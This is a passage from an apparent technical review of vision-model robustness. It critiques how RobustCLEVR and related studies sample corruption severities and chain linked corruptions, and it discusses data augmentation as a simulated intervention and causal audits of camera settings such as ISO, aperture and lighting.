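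In Experiment 1, each corruption appeared alone and every severity within a fixed range was equally likely. Experiment 2 used mostly half-normal distributions instead. A half-normal value is the size of a normally distributed number, ignoring its sign. Small values are the most likely, but there is no upper limit. If the scale is $s$, the average is

$$s\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80\,s.$$

The table compares the distributions and gives the scores of SPAIR, the best model on clean scenes. For corruptions with several settings, it shows the main one.

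| Corruption | Uniform range | Uniform mean | Half-normal scale | Half-normal mean | SPAIR, uniform | SPAIR, half-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 1 to 11 | 6 | 11 | 8.8 | 71.2 | 69.7 |
| Clouds | 0 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 57.9 | 49.0 |
| Lens distortion | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 39.6 | 23.6 |
| Motion blur | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 47.0 | 31.2 |
| Noise | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 72.1 | 71.1 |
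| Defocus blur | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 3 | 2.4 | 69.9 | 71.9 |
| Gamma | 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 25.2 | 30.9 |

Drenkow and Unberath say the half-normal distribution in Experiment 2 favours mild corruptions while allowing a few strong ones, and they attribute the lower scores on lens distortion and motion blur to this long tail. But lens distortion is on average almost five times as strong in Experiment 2 as in Experiment 1, and about 74% of its values exceed 0.1, the maximum in Experiment 1.

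The other scores follow the same pattern. SPAIR, like every other model except eMORL, did worse on the five corruptions whose average rose and better on the two whose average fell. Even on clean scenes, eMORL's score differed by about two points between the experiments, which suggests that they used different trained copies of it.

Gamma is harder to interpret. A gamma of 1 leaves the picture unchanged, and the uniform range in Experiment 1 starts at 1. The half-normal distribution in Experiment 2 has a scale of 1 and starts at 0, so about 68% of its values are below 1. If the published settings are exact, most pictures in Experiment 2 changed in brightness in the opposite direction from those in Experiment 1. However, the settings may omit an offset of 1.

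These differences changed the scores more than the ranking. In both experiments, SPAIR was best on five corruptions and GNM was best on gamma and lens distortion. Some lower rankings changed. On clouds, for example, IODINE led GENESISv2 by 39.5 to 38.4 with uniform severities but trailed it by 32.8 to 35.7 with half-normal ones.

One could test whether the distribution's shape matters by giving the half-normal and uniform distributions the same average. For lens distortion, a half-normal scale of about 0.063 would match the uniform distribution's average of 0.05. Any remaining difference in scores would reflect how the severities are spread around that average.

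### When corruptions occur together

Real corruptions are often linked. Low light, for instance, can lead to noise and to a longer exposure, which blurs moving objects. Testing darkness, blur and noise separately would miss their combined effect.

Links between corruptions can change a ranking even when each corruption stays equally common. Consider two more classifiers.

| Condition | Model C | Model D |
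|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 88% |
| Fog only | 80% | 78% |
| Noise only | 80% | 78% |
| Fog and noise | 30% | 70% |

Suppose 10% of pictures have fog and 10% have noise. If the two are independent, only 1% of pictures have both, and Model C is more accurate overall, at 87.6% compared with 86.0% for Model D. If fog and noise always occur together, 10% of pictures have both, and Model D is more accurate, at 86.2% compared with 84.0%. Model C is better on clean pictures, pictures with only fog and pictures with only noise, so a benchmark that tests one corruption at a time would not show that Model D can be more accurate overall.

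Testing every combination of corruptions quickly becomes impractical. With $\ell$ levels for each of $n$ corruptions, counting "none" as a level, there are $\ell^n$ combinations. Four corruptions at six levels each give $6^4=1{,}296$, while ImageNet-C's 15 types would give about 470 billion. These counts assume the corruptions are applied in a fixed order, but adding noise to a picture and then blurring it gives a different result from blurring it first.

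*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tested one image classifier on all 1,296 combinations of speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation. It searched for combinations that caused many mistakes while keeping the pictures similar to the originals. It kept a combination if no other was at least as good on both counts and better on one.

With one measure of similarity, the list had 27 entries. Eighteen combined two or more corruptions, so a test of single corruptions would have missed them. The other nine were single corruptions, out of 20 possible ones. Arif and colleagues tested only one image classifier, so their results do not show whether combinations would change how models rank.

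In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) used different methods to train networks on clean pictures and six single corruptions, then tested them on 160 combinations of two to six corruptions. Some networks learned to produce similar features for differently corrupted versions of a picture, but this improved accuracy on combinations only slightly. The similarity of a network's features across single corruptions also did not predict its accuracy on combinations.

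A network with a separate module to undo each corruption did better. However, Mason and colleagues chose the modules according to which corruptions were in each test picture, and this information would not normally come with a camera's pictures. Also, some of their corruptions, such as inverted colours and swirls, are unlike common camera faults.

*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests one corruption at a time because mixed corruptions, though sometimes more realistic, make it harder to tell which one caused a mistake. Testing corruptions separately helps find a model's weaknesses, but predicting how it will perform in use also requires testing realistic combinations.

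### A chain of linked corruptions

Experiment 3 in RobustCLEVR links seven corruptions in a chain. Each step adds one corruption to the image, so the image at the gamma step also has any clouds and blur from earlier steps. The severity of each corruption is supposed to depend on the one before it.

Write $c$ for the strength of the clouds, $b$ for blur, $g$ for gamma and $d$ for lens distortion. Let $\varepsilon$ be a new random number between 0 and 1 at each step. The published equations for the first four steps are

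$$c=\begin{cases}0&\text{with probability }0.75\\ \text{half-normal with scale }0.3&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$b=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }c>0.2\\ \text{a random whole number from 1 to 9}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$g=\begin{cases}1+0.1\,\varepsilon&\text{if }b\le 3\\ 1+\varepsilon&\text{if }b>3\end{cases}\qquad d=\begin{cases}0.05\,\varepsilon&\text{if }g>1.2\\ 0.5\,\varepsilon&\text{if }g\le 1.2\end{cases}$$

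Motion blur, defocus blur and noise follow. The table compares GNM and SPAIR on independent corruptions and in the chain, using the half-normal version of each test.

| Corruption or step | GNM, independent | SPAIR, independent | GNM, chain | SPAIR, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds | 30.0 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 69.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 52.8 | 69.7 | 53.0 | 68.7 |
| Gamma | 51.8 | 30.9 | 55.5 | 58.7 |
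| Lens distortion | 27.1 | 23.6 | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Motion blur | 24.9 | 31.2 | 48.8 | 46.5 |
| Defocus blur | 58.4 | 71.9 | 48.4 | 46.4 |
| Noise | 56.7 | 71.1 | 47.1 | 47.1 |

GNM beats SPAIR by about 21 points in the independent gamma test but trails it by about three points at the gamma step of the chain. On motion blur and defocus blur, GNM trails SPAIR in the independent test but leads in the chain. With uniform severities, GNM leads on gamma in both tests, 45.5 to 25.2 and 53.3 to 46.8.

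Drenkow and Unberath conclude that a model's measured robustness depends on the assumed causal model and its distributions. The scores support this broad conclusion, but they don't show that the links between corruptions caused the reversal.

Clouds are the clearest example. They come first in the chain, so they depend on no other corruption and appear alone at that step. Yet SPAIR's score is 69.6 in the chain and 49.0 in the independent test. The main reason is that three quarters of the scenes in the chain have no clouds. Combining SPAIR's earlier scores in these proportions gives

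$$0.75\times 73.0+0.25\times 49.0=67.0,$$

where 73.0 is its score on clean scenes. This accounts for most of the difference without any links between corruptions.

Gamma is also milder in the chain, where it never exceeds 2, than in Experiment 1, where it ranged from 1 to 3. The equations imply that it averages about 1.3 in the chain, with about 48% of values at or below 1.1. In Experiment 1, gamma cut SPAIR's score from 73.0 on clean scenes to 25.2, but GNM's only from 61.0 to 45.5. A milder gamma should therefore help SPAIR much more than GNM, which alone could explain the reversal.

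In the independent tests, lens distortion had one setting for bending the picture and another for separating its colours, but the chain's equations include only the setting for bending. This may be why adding lens distortion lowered SPAIR's score by only 5.5 points in the chain.

In the equations as published, the later links in the chain have little or no effect. The strength of the motion blur doesn't depend on the lens distortion. Defocus blur varies only if one of the motion blur settings is exactly zero, which has a probability of zero, so the defocus blur stays fixed and the noise always comes from the same distribution. Only three of the chain's six links therefore make one severity depend on another.

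Drenkow and Unberath tested the chain with both uniform and half-normal severities, but the appendix gives only one set of equations. Readers therefore can't work out from the equations why SPAIR scored 58.7 at the gamma step in one version and 46.8 in the other.

The chain also does not represent a typical camera. Drenkow and Unberath chose its links to produce varied and complex pictures. For example, thick clouds lead to the weakest blur, and strong gamma leads to weak lens distortion.

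A control experiment could isolate the effect of the links. Researchers could generate the severities for all 10,000 scenes from the chain, then shuffle each corruption's values separately among the scenes. Each corruption would keep the same set of severities, but strong blur would no longer tend to occur with strong gamma. If the ranking of GNM and SPAIR differed between the original and shuffled scenes by more than chance would explain, the links would be responsible.

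## What do causal models of image formation add?

A causal model of image formation describes how the scene, the camera and the software together produce a picture. It helps to decide which pictures are out of distribution. It also explains when data augmentation should make a vision model more robust, and can help engineers find which part of the imaging process causes the vision model's mistakes.

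Experiments on several image datasets support the explanation of augmentation. The method for tracing errors is newer, and its tests so far use simulated imaging conditions.

### Augmentation as an imitated intervention

A classifier trained on photographs in which most cows stand on pasture and most camels stand in deserts may learn to rely on the landscape, and then fail on a cow in a desert. Photographing cows in deserts would help, but is rarely practical. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, argue that altering the existing photographs can sometimes serve the same purpose.

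In this causal model, the label $y$ (the animal) causes some features $h_y$ of the picture, such as the animal's shape. The domain $d$ (the landscape) causes other features $h_d$, such as the background colours. The picture is a function of both sets of features, $x=f(h_d,h_y)$. A hidden common cause, such as the country where the photographer works, influences both the animal and the landscape. The background therefore predicts the animal in the training set, although changing the background would not change the animal.

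Augmentation imitates an intervention on $h_d$ if

$$\text{aug}\big(f(h_d,h_y)\big)=f\big(do(h_d),h_y\big).$$

Altering the finished picture must give the same result as changing the conditions before taking it. A fog program meets this requirement if it produces the picture the camera would have taken of the same scene in fog. The flat fog in ImageNet-C doesn't quite meet it, because it doesn't vary with how far away each object is.

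The condition also requires the alteration to leave $h_y$ unchanged, which is stricter than keeping the label correct. Ilse and colleagues show the difference with PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. They trained a network on three of the styles and tested it on the fourth. Random rotations sharply lowered accuracy, even though an upside-down horse is still a horse. Ilse and colleagues suggest that a network normally benefits from animals and people usually being upright, and that rotation removes this clue.

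Using all ten alterations together gave an average accuracy of 58.8%, compared with 67.1% for ordinary training. Using only changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue gave 74.9%. Most of this gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%.

Ilse and colleagues chose the alterations by training a second network to recognise the domain, such as "cartoon", from pictures altered in one way at a time. They kept the alterations that made the domain hardest to recognise. The procedure needs a sensible list of alterations to start from, because one that turned every picture solid grey would hide the animal as well as the domain.

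In tasks such as outlining objects, altering an image sometimes changes the correct answer. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that if a scan is bent or mirrored, the outline of a tumour must be bent or mirrored in the same way. The outline doesn't need to change when noise is added.

### Covering the conditions that matter

An alteration also has to produce the conditions the model will be used in. Ilse and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits from MNIST, rotated by 0, 30, 60 or 90 degrees. They trained each network on three of the angles and tested it on the fourth.

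| Test angle | Ordinary training | With random rotations |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 75.4% | 96.1% |
| 30° | 93.4% | 95.9% |
| 60° | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| 90° | 79.6% | 95.9% |

Ordinary training worked fairly well at 30 and 60 degrees, which lie between angles in the training set, but much less well at the two ends. Adding random rotations through the full circle removed the difference. A network trained only on simulated light fog and then tested in thick fog is like the network tested at 0 degrees, because both face conditions outside their training range. Castro and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees good performance on kinds of variation missing from the training data.

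Altering training data can help even if it changes only some of the features caused by the domain. Ilse and colleagues simulated data with five features caused by the domain and five by the label, then added random noise to some of the features during training. Adding noise to all five domain features worked as well as removing them. Adding it to at least three still beat ordinary training, even when the noise also damaged some of the label features. But they note that with real pictures, one usually can't check which features an alteration has changed.

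von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove a related result for networks that learn without labels. They divide the causes of a picture into content $c$, which the alterations never change, and style $s$, which they may change. Content may influence style, but not the reverse. An altered picture is then a counterfactual: the picture that would have resulted from the same content with a different style.

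The network $g$ sees pairs of pictures, $x$ and $\tilde x$, that share their content. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2-H\big(g(x)\big).$$

The first term rewards similar features for both pictures. The second is the entropy, which is high when the features of different pictures are spread out, so the network cannot minimize the loss by giving every picture the same features. At the minimum, the features equal $h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$, so they contain all the information about the content and no information about style beyond what the content determines.

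The proof needs strong assumptions. Every style variable must have some chance of changing, the training data must be unlimited, and training must find the best possible network. Each image must also determine its content and style exactly. Thick fog violates this last assumption because two different objects behind it can look the same.

An experiment with computer-rendered objects shows how much can go wrong in practice. Von Kügelgen and colleagues made pairs of pictures either by editing the finished image or by changing the scene before rendering it. They then tested how well a simple classifier could recognise the seven object classes from the network's features.

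| What changed | Accuracy, editing the image | Accuracy, changing the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 42% | 100% |
| Position (by small crops, for edited images) | 14% | 100% |
| Rotation | 33% | 100% |
| Colour and rotation | 59% | 100% |
| Colour and position | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give about 14%. Editing colours in the image therefore did not have the same effect as changing the colours of the object and its lighting. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, one reason is that the colour edits produce combinations the rendering program never would, and the network can use these instead of the object's shape to match the two pictures. Cropping and colour edits together removed enough of the shortcuts.

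In this theory, the choice of alterations determines what counts as content. If blur is one of them, fine detail becomes style, and a network that learns to ignore style will discard it. This helps if only blur affects the detail, but it does harm if the model needs the detail to tell two classes apart. For this reason, von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care in medical imaging.

### When a corruption gives away the class

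A corruption can also mislead a model by occurring mostly with one class. Ilse and colleagues tested an extreme case with coloured digits. Digits from 0 to 4 formed one class and digits from 5 to 9 the other, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of training pictures but only 10% of test pictures.

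An ordinary network reached 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% in the test, because it had learned to rely on colour. A network trained with random hues and small shifts in position scored 74.1% in the test, close to the best possible. The random hue replaced the original one, so the network could no longer use colour to predict the label.

Adding snow is less effective, because it does not replace the weather already in the picture. Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of snowploughs, 800 of them with snow, and 1,000 pictures of buses, 50 of them with snow. Then 800 of the 850 snowy pictures (94%) show snowploughs, and 950 of the 1,150 clear pictures (83%) show buses.

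If a program adds snow to a random half of all the pictures, 900 snowplough pictures and about 525 bus pictures have snow. Only 63% of snowy pictures now show a snowplough. But 100 clear snowplough pictures and 475 clear bus pictures remain, so 83% of clear pictures still show a bus. Adding snow to more pictures at random reduces the number of clear pictures but doesn't change this percentage.

The engineer could instead add snow to 750 of the clear bus pictures, so that 800 pictures in each class have snow. This removes the link between snow and snowploughs only if the network cannot distinguish artificial snow from real snow. If it can, it can still learn to associate real snow with snowploughs, which appear in 94% of the pictures with real snow.

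Networks can pick up much subtler differences than this. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues examined 47 pretrained networks and found that their features often reveal how software processed a picture. A simple classifier could identify which of six JPEG settings had been used with more than 80% accuracy from the features of many CLIP-like models. Even with 95% of each picture covered, the features of all the CLIP-like models predicted the camera's manufacturer better than chance.

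These traces affected recognition mainly when they were linked to the class. Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by finding the most similar training pictures. When pictures of other classes shared the test picture's JPEG setting and pictures of its own class did not, accuracy could change substantially. When all the training pictures shared one setting and the test picture had another, accuracy was only slightly below normal.

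That second arrangement resembles an ordinary robustness test, which corrupts every class in the same way. A model that relies on a link between corruption and class could therefore score well on ImageNet-C. To detect that reliance, a tester has to vary the corruption separately for each class.

Links of this kind arise easily during data collection. Castro and colleagues describe a plan to train a model on prostate scans from a research study and then use it in clinics. The study scanned mostly younger patients with a high-resolution scanner, whereas the clinics have ordinary scanners. Because the scanner and the patients' ages both differ, the model could learn that image quality predicts cancer.

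Removing bad pictures can also create a link between blur and cancer. Suppose 10% of both sharp and blurred scans show cancer, and a curator discards 80% of the blurred scans of healthy patients but keeps every scan with cancer. Of every 100 blurred scans, 10 with cancer and 18 without remain, so about 36% of the blurred scans now show cancer, compared with 10% of the sharp ones. Castro and colleagues call this selection bias and recommend drawing a causal diagram that includes how people chose the data.

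Augmentation seems to make networks less sensitive to traces of image processing and camera settings. Ramos and colleagues found these traces weakest in self-supervised models, which usually train on strongly altered images. They also trained a CLIP-like model with and without augmentation, and the features of the version trained with augmentation contained less information about the traces.

### Tracing mistakes to the camera and the scene

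An engineer who knows only that a model fails on noisy pictures does not know what to change. In dim light, a photographer can open the aperture, which leaves less of the scene in focus; lengthen the exposure, which blurs moving objects; or raise the ISO setting (the camera's sensitivity), which adds noise. A single photograph may have all three faults.

To separate these causes, *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, by Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, starts with a graph of the imaging process. Arrows run from light, exposure time, aperture and ISO to the image. Other arrows connect these factors, since light affects which settings a camera uses and one setting affects another. The image determines the model's answer, and comparing that answer with the correct label gives a score $M$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a mistake.

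The audit estimates the average causal effect of changing a factor $V$ from $v$ to $\tilde v$:

$$\text{ACE}_M(V:v\to\tilde v)=\mathbb{E}[M\mid do(V=\tilde v)]-\mathbb{E}[M\mid do(V=v)].$$

This is the difference in average score between taking every picture with $V=\tilde v$ and taking every picture with $V=v$. Factors that depend on $V$ change with it, while the others vary as usual.

Simply comparing pictures that happen to have different settings can give a very different answer. Consider a camera with these figures.

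| | Bright light | Darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of photographs | 60% | 40% |
| Share of these with high ISO | 10% | 90% |
| Model's accuracy with low ISO | 90% | 70% |
| Model's accuracy with high ISO | 88% | 68% |

Bright pictures with high ISO make up 6% of the total and dark ones 36%, so the model's accuracy on all high-ISO pictures is

$$\frac{0.06\times 88+0.36\times 68}{0.42}=70.9\%.$$

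On low-ISO pictures it is

$$\frac{0.54\times 90+0.04\times 70}{0.58}=88.6\%.$$

The gap of about 18 percentage points overstates the harm from high ISO, because most of the high-ISO pictures are dark and the model does badly in the dark at either setting. Light is a confounder, a common cause of the ISO setting and the accuracy.

Adjusting for a confounder $W$ means comparing pictures with the same value of $W$, then averaging over how common each value is overall:

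$$\mathbb{E}[M\mid do(V=v)]=\sum_w P(W=w)\,\mathbb{E}[M\mid V=v,W=w].$$

If every picture were taken at high ISO, the accuracy would be $0.6\times 88+0.4\times 68=80\%$. At low ISO, it would be $0.6\times 90+0.4\times 70=82\%$. The causal effect of high ISO is therefore a loss of only 2 points, so lowering the ISO would recover 2 points rather than 18.

The graph shows which factors to adjust for, and adjusting for all of them can be a mistake. For example, darkness lowers accuracy both directly and by leading the camera to use high ISO. In this example, its full effect is a drop of 21.6 points, from 89.8% to 68.2%. Adjusting for ISO would remove the part of the drop caused by high ISO and give only 20 points.

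Real factors have many possible values, so few pictures match exactly. Drenkow and colleagues therefore use an S-learner, which trains a single model $\hat\mu(w,v)$ to predict the score from the factor and its confounders. They use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For each of $N$ pictures, the audit predicts the score with the factor set to $\tilde v$ and again with it set to $v$, keeping the confounders $w_i$ as they were. The estimate is the average difference:

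$$\widehat{\text{ACE}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat\mu(w_i,\tilde v)-\hat\mu(w_i,v)\big).$$

The calculation uses ordinary photographs, so nobody has to photograph the scenes again. But the data must include enough photographs of each relevant combination of lighting and camera settings. In the ISO example, only 40 of every 1,000 photographs are dark with low ISO. If the camera always raised the ISO in the dark, there would be none, and the random forest would have to extrapolate the model's performance on them from other photographs. This could be a serious problem with cameras that choose their settings automatically.

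An average can also hide where the harm occurs. If a high ISO caused a loss of 5 points in the dark and none in bright light, the average loss in this example would still be 2 points, but the loss would be 5 points for a camera used only at night.

### Tests against simulated interventions

To check the estimates, Drenkow and colleagues created images for which they knew the true effects. They generated ten random graphs, each with five corruptions from the ImageNet-C family, and linked each pair with probability 0.5. Each corruption had a severity of 0, 1 or 2, which could depend on the severities of others. For each graph, they applied the resulting combinations to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

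To find the true effect of a corruption, they intervened on its severity. They set it to 0 in every picture, resampled the other severities from the graph, and measured accuracy, then did the same with the severity set to 1. They compared the difference in accuracy with the audit's estimate, which used only the original mixture of pictures.

For three classifiers, the estimates were off by an average of 0.76 to 0.91 percentage points. The largest error was 2.9 points, for an effect of 12.9 points. The estimates are accurate enough to identify a severe weakness, but not always to rank two similar models. In one graph, impulse noise lowered accuracy by 4.5 points for ConvNeXt-B and 4.9 points for Swin-B, another modern classifier. The audit estimated drops of 6.6 and 6.1 points, which reverses their order.

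The true effects also depended heavily on which other corruptions were present. The next table gives the change in ResNet-50's accuracy, in percentage points, when a corruption's severity goes from 0 to 1. Graphs A and B are two of the ten.

| Corruption | On its own | In graph A | In graph B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | −29.1 | −7.0 | −12.4 |
| Shot noise | −19.0 | −3.6 | |
| Gaussian noise | −16.7 | | −5.9 |
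| Contrast | −14.1 | | −27.2 |
| Pixelation | −12.8 | −5.3 | −3.9 |
| Saturation | −11.8 | −11.5 | |
| Gaussian blur | −10.6 | −7.0 | −4.8 |

On its own, impulse noise lowers accuracy about twice as much as contrast does, but in graph B contrast lowers it more than twice as much as impulse noise. Some effects are smaller in the graphs, probably in part because ResNet-50's average accuracy was already low (39.8% in graph A and 33.4% in graph B), so it would have misclassified many of the noisy images even without the noise. A corruption's effect can also grow when it makes other corruptions more severe.

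This is better evidence that links and combinations matter than the reversal in RobustCLEVR, because every figure here is for the same network and the same step in severity. In RobustCLEVR, the severities of the corruptions changed as well.

The audits also revealed differences between models with similar average accuracy. In graph B, ConvNeXt-B averaged 53.4% and Swin-B 55.8%. Contrast lowered accuracy by 22.5 points for ConvNeXt-B and 17.1 for Swin-B, but pixelation lowered it by only 2.4 points for ConvNeXt-B and 8.3 for Swin-B. These figures would be more useful than the averages to an engineer who expects low-resolution images.

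### Does the audit need the right graph?

Engineers will rarely know every arrow in the graph, so Drenkow and colleagues repeated the audits with graphs they had deliberately made wrong. Deleting up to four arrows raised the average error by about 0.4 points, and adding up to four raised it by at most 0.04. They conclude that the method tolerates such mistakes.

Extra arrows should do little harm. An arrow only allows for an influence, and if that influence turns out to be zero, the audit has adjusted for a factor it could have ignored. A missing arrow is more dangerous because the audit may fail to adjust for a confounder.

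But the small loss from missing arrows could also mean that there was little confounding. A random graph with five corruptions has five arrows on average, so deleting four removes most of them. If the estimates barely change, the adjustment was contributing little. In the ISO example, deleting the arrow from light to ISO would change the estimated effect from 2 points to 18. Reporting the error of an unadjusted comparison would show how much the causal step adds.

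The test also assumed that the auditor had measured every factor, and its simulated corruptions did not depend on what the pictures showed. In real collections, the subject of the photograph is an obvious confounder. People tend to photograph birds with long lenses, and many bird species are hard to tell apart, so an auditor who ignores the subject could attribute errors to the lens when they come from the similarity between species.

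### Audits of other vision tasks

Drenkow and colleagues also audited the six object-centric models from RobustCLEVR, all trained on clean scenes. They rendered new scenes with varying light, exposure and aperture, and varied the noise by changing how many cycles the rendering program used. The table gives each model's average mIoU as a percentage and each factor's estimated effect on it in percentage points.

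| Model | Average mIoU | Light | Aperture | Exposure | Render cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 57.8 | 12.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| SPAIR | 57.5 | 3.1 | 2.8 | −0.3 | 1.6 |
| IODINE | 42.9 | 2.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| SPACE | 36.1 | 12.4 | −1.4 | 1.7 | −1.2 |
| GENESISv2 | 27.4 | −6.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| eMORL | 17.6 | −8.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

GNM and SPAIR have almost the same average score, but lighting affects GNM four times as much as SPAIR. Drenkow and colleagues therefore judge SPAIR more robust. In RobustCLEVR, however, gamma, which also changes brightness, harmed SPAIR much more than GNM. Gamma alters the finished image, while lighting also changes shadows and reflections in the scene, so a model robust to one may not be robust to the other. The two studies may also have used different trained copies of the models.

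IODINE looks even more robust than SPAIR but finds objects much less accurately. As with relative robustness, a small effect is only useful if the model is accurate enough to begin with.

These estimates are harder to trust than those for classifiers, because Drenkow and colleagues did not check them against interventions. An earlier version of the paper (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) ranked SPACE and SPAIR as the two best models and SPACE as the more robust. In the final version, SPACE is far behind on average and very sensitive to light. SPACE's scores varied widely between training runs in *ClevrTex*, which may explain the change.

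The last test concerned optical flow, the task of estimating how each part of a picture moves between two video frames. The estimated effects varied by factor, with aperture mattering most, but were nearly identical for all three networks. Changing the aperture, for instance, had an effect of 57.7 on one network's error and 58.0 on that of the other two. Drenkow and colleagues nevertheless write that the audits revealed sensitivities that differ between models.

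### What stands in the way of real audits

No audit of this kind has yet traced a model's failures on photographs from a camera in real use. Even the rendered scenes were only partly realistic, because the links between light, exposure and aperture followed the structure of a camera but their strengths were set at random.

The main obstacle is that most public datasets leave out the Exif tags, where cameras usually record their settings. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their tags, including exposure, aperture and ISO. An audit could start from such a collection, but someone would first have to add reliable labels for what the photographs show and estimate how bright each scene was.

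Someone also has to supply the graph. Drenkow and colleagues argue that this is easier for cameras than for problems in medicine or economics, where researchers use the same methods, because engineers understand the physics of cameras well. Their argument is reasonable for the links between light, aperture and noise, but less convincing for photographers' habits or a phone's undisclosed software. In the 2024 version, they acknowledge that they did not address how to verify a graph for a specific real setting.

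A successful audit would find a weakness but not fix it. If high ISO causes many mistakes, an engineer might add noisy pictures to the training set, fit a better lens or choose another model, but would have to test which of these works. Adding noisy pictures may not be enough, since in RobustCLEVR, training on gamma-corrupted pictures seemed to help SPAIR but not GNM.

### Estimating difficulty from the picture itself

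When the camera settings are missing, one could try to judge from the pictures alone how hard a collection will be for a model. Image quality metrics score pictures, usually in a way that matches people's ratings. In *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, Drenkow and Unberath (2025) asked whether these scores also predict a classifier's mistakes.

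Their basic graph has arrows from the picture $X$ to the quality score $Q$ and, through the classifier's answer, to its performance $M$. There is no arrow from $Q$ to $M$, so changing the score by hand would not change the performance. Once the picture is known, the two are independent:

$$Q\perp M\mid X.$$

Drenkow and Unberath take this as a reason to expect quality scores to be poor predictors, but the graph alone does not justify that expectation. If two teachers mark the same essays separately, their marks are also independent once the essay is known, yet the marks may agree closely because both teachers respond to the same strengths. Similarly, Drenkow and Unberath explain that $Q$ and $M$ can be correlated if they depend on the same features of the picture. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

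They tested four existing metrics on all 75 conditions in ImageNet-C, using three classifiers. They also tried two kinds of score that use information about the task. One was the confidence of another trained classifier, and the other, ZSCLIP-IQA, was how closely CLIP matched the picture to any of the 1,000 class names. In the table, the AUROC measures how well a score separates pictures that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong, and guessing gives 50%. The rank correlation compares average scores with accuracies across the 75 conditions.

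| Score | AUROC for single pictures | Rank correlation over conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Existing quality metrics | 48–60% | 0.01–0.43 |
| Another classifier's confidence | 73–85% | 0.61–0.98 |
| CLIP's match to the class names | 67–69% | 0.74–0.82 |

The existing metrics were weak predictors, so a picture that looks poor to people is not necessarily hard for a classifier. CLIP's match between an image and the class names was a better predictor, without training on ImageNet's labels. But it is less clearly a measure of image quality, because a sharp photograph of an unusual chair might match every class name badly. Drenkow and Unberath accept that a picture's content also affects its difficulty.

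The causal graph helped organise this comparison, but the evidence for the new CLIP score is correlational. An engineer cannot use the score to determine whether light, focus or ISO caused a mistake, though an audit with camera settings might reveal this. The score's advantage also shrinks in more realistic collections. When Drenkow and Unberath corrupted only 1 to 20% of the pictures, at the three lowest severities, its average AUROC was 64%, compared with 57% for the best existing metric.
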